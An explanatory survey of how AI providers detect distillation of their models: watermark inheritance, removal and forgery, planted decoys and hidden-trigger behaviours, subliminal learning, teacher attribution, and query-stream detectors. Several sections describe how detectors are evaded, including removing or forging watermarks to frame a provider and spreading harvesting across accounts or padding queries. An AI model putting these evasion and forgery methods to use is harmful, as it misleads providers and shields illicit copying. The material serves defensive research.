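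Yi and colleagues report that their method preserves the student's general ability. Their scores support this for green lists with longer windows, where removing the watermark erased 6% to 30% of the improvement from distillation on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). With SynthID-Text, removal erased 83% to 95% of the improvement on the same tests, but the improvement was only about 2 points, so chance may account for some of that loss. With the one-token green list, distillation raised the TruthfulQA score from 37.7 to 45.3, and removal lowered it to 38.4.

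Both studies used small students and a single 9-billion-parameter teacher. They show that a distiller can greatly weaken a watermark, but not that a large student could lose it completely without much downside.

### Mixed data and further training

A distiller can also weaken a watermark unintentionally by training on answers from more than one watermarked teacher. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from a green-list teacher and 100,000 from a SynthID-Text teacher. The student's green-list p-value was 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 10⁻²⁸ for a student of the green-list teacher alone. Its SynthID-Text p-value was 0.003, compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ for a student of the SynthID-Text teacher alone. Each z-score was roughly half as large, about what one would expect when each mark covers half the data. A provider could compensate by testing four to six times as much text.

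In another test, all the teachers used green lists with different random keys. Detection became harder as the number of teachers grew, while the student's quality stayed about the same. A laboratory that buys answers from many companies therefore gets some protection from detection without extra effort.

Marked text can be detectable even when it makes up a small share of the training data. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) found a significant signal in all four models tested when 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens were marked. At 0.7%, the signal remained significant only in the two larger models, which had 8 and 9 billion parameters. The threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.05, which one in 20 models not trained on marked text would reach by chance, so an accusation would need much stronger evidence.

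The watermark signal is also weaker when a provider fails to mark some of its own text. Anthropic warns that several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably mark their text when a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature.

The effect of further training depends on where the mark is. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) put two kinds of mark into image classifiers, one in the features and one in the logits, and tested five removal procedures on their students. Most of the procedures involved more training. The mark in the features survived all five in every student that had learned it, but after four of them the mark in the logits was no longer detected in any student. One procedure also made a student of an unmarked teacher test positive. Language models may behave differently, but someone who distills a model and then trains the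 student with reinforcement learning could erode a watermark without knowing it was there.

### How watermark designers respond

*MarkTune* (2025), which builds a watermark into a model's weights, argues that anyone without the key, such as a distiller, can't tell whether they have removed the mark. In its test, a student the same size as the teacher kept most of the mark. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 98.2% of the teacher's texts and 91.6% of the student's. The conditions favored the watermark, because the student had the teacher's architecture and trained on its token probabilities. The paper leaves smaller students as an open problem.

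A public detector would weaken this argument. According to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), Anthropic plans to release a detection API for Claude's watermark. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the mark at present because AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. A public detector would help an accused company check the evidence against it, but also help a distiller check whether any of the mark remained.

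Designers can also improve the detector after the distiller has finished training. In the TextSeal experiments, Sander and colleagues gave more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice of words, which lowered the p-value for the same student from 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. A distiller therefore has to remove enough of the watermark to evade future detectors as well as current ones.

Pan and colleagues recommend that providers use a wider variety of watermarks, because the team's own removal methods assume that the bias depends on the last few tokens. Watermarks that work on whole sentences would avoid that weakness, but the team considers them too slow for live services.

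### Forged marks

A distiller who can estimate a watermark's bias can use it to forge the watermark as well as remove it. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on marked text from Llama-3.1-8B, estimated the bias, and applied it to an unmarked model as it generated text. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, a green-list detector flagged 82% of the teacher's creative writing and 93% of the forgeries. For SynthID-Text, the figures were 98% and 84%.

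The method was less reliable in other tests. For book reports with SynthID-Text, the detector flagged 13% of the forgeries, compared with 9% of the same model's ordinary text, so the forgery had almost no effect. When the teacher came from a different model family, the detector flagged about half of the forgeries.

Forgery could make a provider appear responsible for harmful text. Yi and colleagues tested this with harmful requests. The teacher answered at most 9% of them, while the forging students answered 82% to 97%. On a second set of requests, the forged SynthID-Text answers showed stronger evidence of the watermark (median p-value about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵) than the teacher's own replies did (3 × 10⁻¹³).

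An attacker can also misuse genuine marked text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" spoofing, in which small edits reverse the meaning of a marked passage but leave most of the mark in place. Some designers tie the watermark to the text's meaning so that such edits break the mark, but standard measures of meaning often miss a change of only a few words.

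An outsider could also make an innocent laboratory's model look like a copy. Anyone can get genuine marked text from the provider and post it where the laboratory collects training data, so this wouldn't require forgery.

### What a positive test establishes

A very low p-value in Xu and colleagues' test is strong evidence that the student's word choices depend on the provider's secret key. Barring forgery or an error in the test, the student must have learned from watermarked text. The researchers point out that their test detects whether the student trained on any watermarked text, not whether it trained on particular replies.

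The student's developer may have harvested the watermarked text through false accounts, bought it in a dataset without knowing its origin, or collected it from public web pages and shared transcripts. The text may also have come from another student that had inherited the watermark. The p-value doesn't show which of these happened or whether the provider's terms allowed the use.

Developers will probably train on watermarked text unintentionally more often. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the marking applies worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the watermark even if a company used Claude only to tidy, translate or format it. Anthropic describes the watermark as a way of determining the likelihood that Claude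 "was involved in writing the text". A model trained on recent web pages may therefore pick up some of Claude's watermark even if its developer has never opened a Claude account.

The strength of the signal can help separate these explanations, since replies picked up from stray web pages should make up a much smaller share of the training data than replies harvested deliberately. Account records can help more. If the student shows the mark much more strongly on replies sold to a suspicious group of accounts than on similar replies sold to others, the suspicious group's replies probably entered its training data. The provider would still have to show who controlled the accounts and that the replies didn't reach the student's developer through a third party.

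### Keys and thresholds

The provider has to choose its key before the suspected training. If it could pick one afterwards, it could try a million keys on an innocent model and expect to find one with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. Depositing the key with a neutral party in advance would rule this out. The provider also needs to keep the key secret, because a leaked key makes the watermark easier to remove or forge.

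A separate key for each customer would tie a match to an account, which a shared key can't do. It would also split the evidence, because a distiller with 100 equally active accounts would train on 100 different marks, each covering 1% of the harvested text. The provider would also have to test many more keys. With 10,000 customers and a threshold of 0.001, about ten keys would match an innocent model by chance. Keeping the overall risk of a false match at 0.001 would take a threshold of 10⁻⁷ for each key. Even a clear match would show only whose replies entered the training data, not who trained on them, since the customer might have published them.

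The threshold for declaring a match should account for how many models are tested. A provider that tests 50 innocent models at a significance threshold of 0.01 has a 39% chance of flagging at least one. Ma and colleagues argue that false alarms in tests based on token statistics give a distiller plausible deniability.

Calculated p-values can also mislead. In one of the tests by Yi and colleagues, an unmarked model's texts had a median p-value of 0.04 against a fixed green list, perhaps because the list happened to include words the model often used. Combining ten such texts as if they were independent would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, even though the model was unmarked. By contrast, in Sander and colleagues' check on a million unmarked Wikipedia texts, false positives never exceeded the calculated rate.

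A provider can guard against this by running the same test on other models. *Radioactive Feedback*, whose mark passes through a teacher's scores, compares the suspect with a reference pool chosen before the test. If R of the M reference models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (1 + R) / (1 + M)

With M reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + M), so a p-value below 1% requires at least 100 of them. The method flagged all eight marked students and none of the 40 unmarked controls. For a text watermark, the reference models should include some trained on web pages from the same period, so that the test measures how far the suspect exceeds normal exposure.

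When Xu and colleagues introduced their test, they wrote that companies accusing others of distillation lacked statistically grounded ways to support the charge. They cited OpenAI's claim in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's outputs inappropriately. Claude's watermark can't settle Anthropic's accusation about the 16 million exchanges, because those exchanges took place before Anthropic introduced the watermark.

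## Identifying a teacher from decoys, style and statistics

For text without a watermark, a provider has to rely on features that the teacher's replies already had, such as recurring sentence patterns, or on decoys it planted in advance. Decoys are facts or habits that a model is unlikely to have unless it trained on the teacher's replies.

### Fake tools in Claude Code

Anthropic has built decoys into Claude Code, its coding agent. The company accidentally published the agent's source code in March 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A developer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), found a setting that asks Anthropic's server for "fake tools". A coding agent works from a list of tool definitions, each describing an action it can take, such as reading a file. When the setting is on, the server adds definitions of tools that don't exist. The decoys are apparently meant to spoil the training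 data of anyone who records Claude Code's traffic to train a rival model.

Such decoys could also identify a copy. If a suspected student tried to call a tool that only Anthropic had described, it probably learned about the tool from Claude's sessions. But the server adds the definitions after the request has left the user's computer, so a recording of the traffic wouldn't include them. The decoys would reach a distiller's training set only if Claude mentioned or called one of the tools. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens, or on whether students learn to call them.

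The decoys also covered only the part of Claude's traffic that came from sessions in Anthropic's own command-line program. In alex000kim's view, a serious distiller could find a way around them after about an hour with the source code, and the real protection is probably legal.

Honest customers get the decoys too. Tenki, which sells code review software, accepts the aim but objects that the fake tool definitions sit in the same prompt that guides the agent's behavior. An agent that tries to use a fake tool wastes a step, and the customer, who can't see the definition, may struggle to work out why. The definitions also make each request longer. Ten definitions of 150 tokens each would add 300,000 tokens over a session of 200 requests, or 60 cents at $2 per million tokens if Anthropic charged for them in full.

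### Planted facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested invented facts as decoys. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They then added 200-word documents about it to 100 million tokens of ordinary text and trained small models from scratch. To check whether a model had learned the facts, they compared its loss on the true version with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, such as one that placed the pie in France:

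z = (loss on the planted facts − average loss on the altered facts) / standard deviation of the altered losses

A z-score below −1.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The models reached that level when the corpus contained 256 planted documents, less than 0.1% of the training data. Facts with more attributes left a stronger trace, and adding ordinary text weakened it.

A tester with only API access can ask the model where Heritage Pie comes from. If each of the four attributes has 20 equally plausible values, a model that never saw the decoy would guess all four correctly once in 160,000 tries. In practice the guesses aren't random. A model that knows some geography may connect papaya with South America, so the attributes shouldn't be too easy to infer from one another.

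Invented facts are harder to filter out than repeated strings. In Cui and colleagues' tests, filters that remove duplicate text caught random character sequences and identical passages, but missed the Heritage Pie documents because each was worded differently.

The experiment planted documents in a large text collection, whereas a provider would have to plant made-up facts in its replies. It would then give false information to anyone who asked about Argentine food, unless it planted the facts only in replies to traffic it already suspected. A decoy also loses its value once it becomes public. Heritage Pie now appears in a published paper, so a model could learn its ingredients without training on marked data.

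### Secret questions and planted habits

A provider could avoid misleading customers by training the teacher to give an odd answer only to a secret question. But De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that hidden behaviors of this kind mostly don't pass to students. The trigger words rarely occur in ordinary text, so a distiller's prompts seldom set off the behavior, and the training set contains almost no examples of it. De Muri and colleagues got a hidden behavior to transfer by building its trigger from several words that are common individually. Ma and colleagues' x137 mark instead avoids the problem by appearing openly in one trace in ten.

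Another approach is to search for unusual prompts to which the teacher already responds in a distinctive way. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested this with a Mistral teacher and a Llama-2 student trained on its ordinary replies. The student's fingerprint score rose from 0.31 before distillation to 0.88 afterwards, compared with 1.00 for the teacher. Three older fingerprints failed the same test because their scores stayed the same or fell. The result is encouraging but comes from a single student.

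In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher to end its replies with a follow-up question, such as what the user planned to do with the answer. They trained 63 students on about 3,000 replies each, under several conditions, and had another language model judge how often this habit appeared.

| Model | Question in every reply | Question in about 20% of replies | No planted habit |
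|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 90.9% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | 16.0% | 1.7% |

The habit passed to students from three different developers, even when only a fifth of the training replies contained it. But the near-zero rates in the last column make the habit look more distinctive than it is, because the students started as base models, while many commercial assistants already ask follow-up questions. A fair test would compare the suspect with other assistants. Yang and colleagues also didn't test a distiller that rewrites the replies, which could easily delete a closing question.

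Customers didn't seem to mind the habit much. Twenty people rated conversations on a five-point scale, and the average ratings with and without planted habits differed by at most 0.2 points. The conversations were only ten turns long, too short to show whether the questions become irritating in daily use.

### Grammar as a signature

A provider that planted no signal in its outputs can look for patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's text. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on summaries, answers and other text from five candidate teachers, then tried to match each student with its teacher.

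Two obvious ways to identify a student's teacher worked poorly. Picking the teacher whose text most resembled the student's was barely better than guessing. Picking the teacher that best predicted the student's text was also unreliable. For example, Gemma predicted its own student's summaries less well than those of other teachers' students.

Patterns of grammar worked better. The researchers labeled every word with its part of speech and recorded sequences of four labels. "The old red barn" and "a small wooden box" share no words, but both have the pattern article, adjective, adjective, noun. A simple classifier that used the 50 most common patterns identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing among the five teachers would give 20%, and using sequences of words instead gave 44% to 68%.

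Wadhwa and colleagues show that students pick up a teacher's sentence structure, but their classifier's error rate is far too high to support an accusation. More text would reduce random errors but wouldn't separate two teachers with the same habits. The researchers warn that teachers trained on the same data may share habits. The classifier also has to choose one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them.

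### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, achieved much higher accuracy by measuring what changed between an earlier version of a model and the suspected student. They feed text from each candidate teacher to both versions and calculate

score = average loss of the earlier version − average loss of the student

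The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. These invented losses show why the earlier version matters.

| Source of the text | Earlier version's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The student predicts B's text more easily than A's, but so did its earlier version, perhaps because B's text is simple. The student improved most on A's text, which suggests that A is the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues used only the student's loss, they failed to match any student to its teacher for two of their three teachers.

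The table shows how often the full method chose the right teacher. The public models include six that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model.

| Students tested | Candidate teachers | Text given to the test | Right teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trained by the researchers | 4 | The teachers' usual replies | 100% |
| 4 whose teacher had followed unusual instructions | 4 | The teachers' usual replies | 50% |
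| 7 public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 10 | Full traces and answers | 100% |
| The same 7 public models | 10 | Answers only for DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |

The signal appears early in training, and in one experiment 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher. But the method depends heavily on reasoning traces, as the last row shows. A provider has its own traces, while an outside researcher comparing closed models usually doesn't have them. The tester also needs the probabilities the student assigns to text the tester supplies, so a rival that sells access to a closed model can prevent the test by returning only text.

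Choosing the likeliest teacher among candidates is also easier than deciding whether any of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues accuse the top-scoring candidate only if it beats the second by a set margin on two separate collections of prompts. They tested this rule by removing the true teacher from the list, so that any accusation would be false. They made no false accusations in 19 cases when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers. When they had not used the teacher to set the margin, they made five false accusations and detected only 13 of the 19 real cases.

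Suppose a provider checks 100 models and 20 of them are copies of a teacher on its list. At those rates, it would flag about 14 of the copies and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 80 models, so most of its accusations would be false. These rates come from only three teachers and could be quite different for others.

### What the tests found in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tested models whose training history is disputed or unknown. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with an older DeepSeek model and found that OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers.

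They then tested for o1 and o3's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. They measured how much a model's loss on o1's text rises when those characters are replaced with plain codes, again relative to an earlier version of the same model. The increase was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students trained on o1's text, and at most 0.037 in models that presumably hadn't been. In DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.937.

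That figure is about 13 times as large as in any known student of o1, which suggests that something besides distillation contributed to it. DeepSeek-R1 differs from the much older model in many ways, and the measurement reflects all of those differences. The researchers call the quirk a cue rather than standalone evidence, and they describe their findings on disputed models as a preliminary exploration.

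Their test of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shows how a ranking can mislead. The top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, while OpenAI's own o1 ranked low. This suggests that OpenAI copied its Chinese rivals, but the same ranking could also arise if GPT-OSS and both top candidates learned from o1's reasoning. The three would then resemble one another, and o1 would rank too low because its full traces aren't available for comparison. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is far older.

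The evidence is better for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025. Its preview version, from November 2024, makes a good reference, and DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts, but this doesn't show whether Alibaba trained on DeepSeek-R1's output directly or on text from another model that had.

### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits from text that has no visible connection to those traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery of this effect in 2025 by Cloud and colleagues, who called it subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining replies often came to name the owl as its favorite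 animal.

A teacher's preference for owls can pass to a student through the numbers the teacher writes. This seems useful for tracing copies because the distiller would have nothing to find and delete, but the effect is strongest when the teacher and student started as the same base model. Giving a model a preference changes its weights slightly, which affects even the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar way, and it picks up the preference as a result. If the student started with different weights, the changes that reproduce the numbers usually have little to do with owls.

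*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much each kind of difference matters. It counted a transfer as clear if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
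| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually weak. The same seems to hold for skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), text from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, no better than before.

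The distiller's training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked the effect to LoRA, which trains only added weights. They found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this depended partly on how much data the student had. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with very few added weights chose cats 87% of the time, and a fully trained one 3%. With 500,000 lists, which a large distiller could have, the fully trained student strongly preferred cats as well.

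Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when they tested it with the prompt used in training, but in 13% with an empty prompt. A provider wouldn't know which prompt a distiller had used.

A provider could still use subliminal learning to check models built on its own open-weight releases. If a rival used its own base model, the signal would probably be too weak, and a preference for cats would prove little anyway because many models have that preference. Transfer between different models has been stronger with ordinary written answers than with numbers, but Feng and colleagues cite evidence that those answers contained faint hints of the trait, which a careful reader could often find.

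### False matches and hidden copies

A model that identifies itself as another company's assistant may have learned the name from the web rather than from a teacher. Web pages contain many copied conversations in which an assistant gives its name, and a model with little training on its own identity may repeat a common one. A distiller can also easily remove this sign by searching its training data for the teacher's name, and developers often supply the right name in the system prompt. The default prompt for the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues studied identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A planted name such as Ma and colleagues' "Canada Goose" is better evidence, because a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would be unlikely to use it.

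AI-written web text can also cause false positives in the more careful tests. Rawat and colleagues' method subtracts what the earlier version had already learned, but not what the new version learned from web pages collected since. If those pages contain a lot of one assistant's writing, the new version will do better on that assistant's text even if the developer harvested nothing from the assistant. As with watermarks, comparing the suspect with reference models from the same period would help, but only account or network records could show who collected the text.

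A distiller can hide a real match by changing the style of the text. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a system that writes reasoning traces in the style of the student's own model family. Students trained on these traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's own traces, with the same questions and answers. In another version, a model whose license permits distillation also writes the final answers, and the results are essentially the same. The paper argues that this version removes any question about the data's origin. If restyling improves the student, even a developer with nothing to hide has a reason to do it. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their test would then point to the original teacher, the model that rewrote the text, or neither.

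## Recognizing harvesting from the queries

Watermarks and fingerprints can identify a copy only after someone has trained it, but a provider that recognized harvesting from the queries could step in while the distiller was still collecting replies. A detector computes a number from a stream of queries, such as how similar they are to one another, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The provider sets the threshold using traffic it believes to be honest. Every detector depends on an assumption about how honest queries differ from harvesting ones, and the early detectors failed when attackers' queries stopped differing in the assumed way.

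### Distances between queries

The first detectors protected image classifiers. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, measured how far each new image was from the most similar earlier image that the same client had sent and the model had put in the same class. An ordinary client's images differ by varying amounts, and the distances roughly form a bell curve. The attacks of the time started from a few real images and altered them in controlled steps, which produced many nearly equal distances. Once a client has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes the outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

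W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants based on the bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

PRADA detected all three attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits, two within 130 queries and the third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, a detection threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four but gave many false alarms for a simulated car that sent successive pictures of the same sign as it approached. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could restore the bell curve by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries, and conceded that splitting the queries among enough clients would also defeat the test.

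PRADA assumes that attackers mix real and synthetic images, but later attacks used only one kind. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, point out that PRADA doesn't generalize to attacks that use only natural images. *ES Attack* (2020) used only synthetic images, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 tested. PRADA also does poorly on text queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it on them in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users.

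### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading answers

Another approach looks for out-of-distribution queries, meaning inputs unlike those the model was built for. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who query a classifier with public images unrelated to its subject. *D-ADD* (2025) describes a simple test based on the classifier's confidence. A traffic-sign model might give its best guess a probability of 99% for a stop sign but only 30% for a photograph of a dog, so the provider can treat low confidence as suspicious.

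Scores of this kind are weak on text. Liu and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the center of honest queries relative to their spread. It would rank a harvesting query as more unusual than an honest one about 70% of the time. For DATE, a detector of anomalous text, the figure was 49.5%, no better than guessing. A distiller's question about medicine looks ordinary because patients and students ask the same thing.

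Kariyappa and colleagues used such a test to decide which answers to falsify. Dziedzic and colleagues describe these defenses as answering familiar inputs normally and giving wrong or dissimilar predictions for unfamiliar ones. This requires the provider to know in advance what attackers' unfamiliar data will look like. It also protects least against the most efficient attackers, who send familiar inputs and so get correct answers. In Dziedzic and colleagues' comparison of attacks on image classifiers, an attacker with real examples of the task needed fewer than 10,000 queries, while one that invented all its inputs needed 2 million to 20 million. These defenses also give false answers to honest customers who send unusual images.

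*MISLEADER* (2025) drops the assumption that attackers send unfamiliar queries, and it treats all users alike. A provider that does this no longer tries to recognize harvesting and must alter everyone's answers, which has the drawbacks described in earlier sections.

### Making suspicious users pay in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed leaving the model's predictions intact but making the user's computer solve a puzzle before reading each one. The computer has to find an ending for a given string such that the hash of the whole string begins with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so each extra bit doubles the work, while the server can check the solution with a single hash.

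The server sets the puzzle difficulty, k, according to how much the user's queries so far have revealed about the model. To measure this, the provider trains many models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. A query's privacy cost is low when nearly all the models agree, because the answer then reveals little about any one part of the data, and high when they split. In tests on four datasets with eight attacks, attackers' privacy costs rose up to seven times as fast as honest users'. The puzzles increased attackers' computation by a factor of up to 100, and honest users' by a factor of less than two.

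The experiments assumed that an honest user sends a random selection of ordinary inputs. A hospital that sends only the scans its doctors disagree about would look like an attacker and have to do more computation, while an attacker who sends a random sample of ordinary scans would do about the same amount as an honest user. The server also keeps a separate total for each user, so a distiller with many accounts can keep each total lower by spreading its queries among them. Anthropic's policy of charging for blocked requests, described earlier, has a similar aim but charges money instead of requiring computation.

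### What harvesting looks like in prompts

With language models, providers look for patterns across many prompts. Anthropic published an example that approximates prompts it has seen in harvesting campaigns. It begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge", and then asks for insights based on real data and backed by complete reasoning. Any company might use such a prompt to analyze its sales, but Anthropic considers it a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

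Two of the signals in this example are many queries concentrated on a few skills and a template that repeats with different details. Distillers produce both patterns because a student model learns a skill from many varied examples, and the easiest way to get them is to put new problems into a fixed set of instructions.

Requests to spell out reasoning are another signal. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the distiller submits its own reasoning and asks the model to criticize and improve it. The classifiers for reasoning extraction described earlier cover only part of this behavior, because a model can explain someone else's answer without revealing any of its hidden trace.

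Distillers also use models as graders. The prompt contains a question, a student's answer and a rubric that lists criteria and the points for each. Claude returns a score, which the distiller uses as the reward in reinforcement learning. On its own, such a prompt looks like one from a teacher marking homework. According to the Forum, some distillers also ask the model to explain in full how it evaluates answers, including how it weighs different faults.

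Anthropic adds that the content of a harvesting campaign closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. This may be the most useful signal, because repetition alone doesn't distinguish a distiller from a shop that wants 50,000 product descriptions translated. A rival laboratory would learn far more from 50,000 worked solutions to difficult programming problems than from those translations.

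### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Providers have published little about how well their detectors work, and Jiang left query detection out of the benchmark of defenses described earlier. Liu and colleagues provide some of the clearest measurements. Their detector judges a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or many. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the window and a reference sample of honest queries. In words, its square is

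average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another. An honest window then scores 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.40 = 0. In a window that contains harvesting, the queries might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.42 to the reference, for a score of 0.50 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.06. The provider sets the threshold by comparing honest samples with one another, so it needs no examples of harvesting.

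Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack and honest queries. The table compares MMD with older methods they adapted to work on windows. The energy score tests for unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Honest windows flagged | Caught when 5% of the window is harvesting | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
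| Energy score | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

MMD needs large windows. In a test on five of the pairings, with harvesting making up 5% of the traffic, it caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. Five harvesting queries among 100 don't stand out from ordinary variation, but 75 among 1,500 shift the average enough to notice.

The 0.3% false positive rate is probably optimistic. In each pairing, the honest windows came from the same source as the reference, such as film reviews or medical questions. A real provider's customers do thousands of different jobs, and a new customer with a specialized job would also differ from the reference.

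The reference must also be free of harvesting. When Liu and colleagues ran the detector with a reference in which 5% of the queries were attack queries, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of windows with 5% harvesting, because the latter now matched the reference and honest windows did not. If the provider keeps updating the reference with recent traffic, a distiller who increases volume slowly could cause the same problem without intending to.

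*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same weakness to slow growth. Khilar simulated campaigns spread over many accounts and scored each detector by the share of weeks in which it detected the campaign. A calibrated monitor detected naive campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. When the distiller padded its queries with natural text, two of three related detectors never detected the campaign, and the third did so in 50% to 96% of weeks. No deployable detector worked when colluding accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less. Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would be below that share at any provider with more than about a million accounts, unless the provider could narrow its search first.

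Disguise made the simulated campaigns less useful to the distiller. Those that evaded every detector gained at most 42% as much capability as a detectable campaign. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this with a student of 360 million parameters, trained on 3,000 questions and answers. Problems from a public mathematics dataset raised the student's GSM8K accuracy by 10.4 points. Problems rewritten to sound like ordinary users raised it by 4.4 points, and real users' prompts, weighted towards mathematics, raised it by 2.2. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one test, where harder-to-detect queries lowered the student's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A distiller with money could probably make up some of the loss by asking more questions, though neither study measured how many it would need.

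### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a very accurate detector makes mostly false accusations if harvesting is rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harvesting, and the detector catches all of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the upper limit that Anthropic reports for its reasoning-extraction classifier. The detector flags

100 harvesting requests + 0.001 × 999,900 honest requests ≈ 1,100 requests

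and only 100 of these, or 9%, are harvesting. The result depends heavily on how common harvesting is.

| Harvesting requests per million | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 990 | 91% |

A provider that banned an account after a single flag would therefore mostly ban honest customers in the first case. It can do much better by adding up the flags on each account. Suppose a much weaker detector flags 5% of harvesting requests and 0.1% of honest ones. In 1,000 requests, a distiller's account collects about 50 flags and an honest account about one. If the flags on honest requests are independent, an honest account has about a one in 9 million chance of reaching ten, so the provider can set its threshold at ten and still catch nearly every distiller that sends 1,000 requests from one account.

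A detector also has to accumulate evidence over time. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates distillation campaigns in which each account begins with cover traffic indistinguishable from a casual user's and only later shows the pattern of systematic extraction. A detector that cleared accounts after their first week would miss that pattern.

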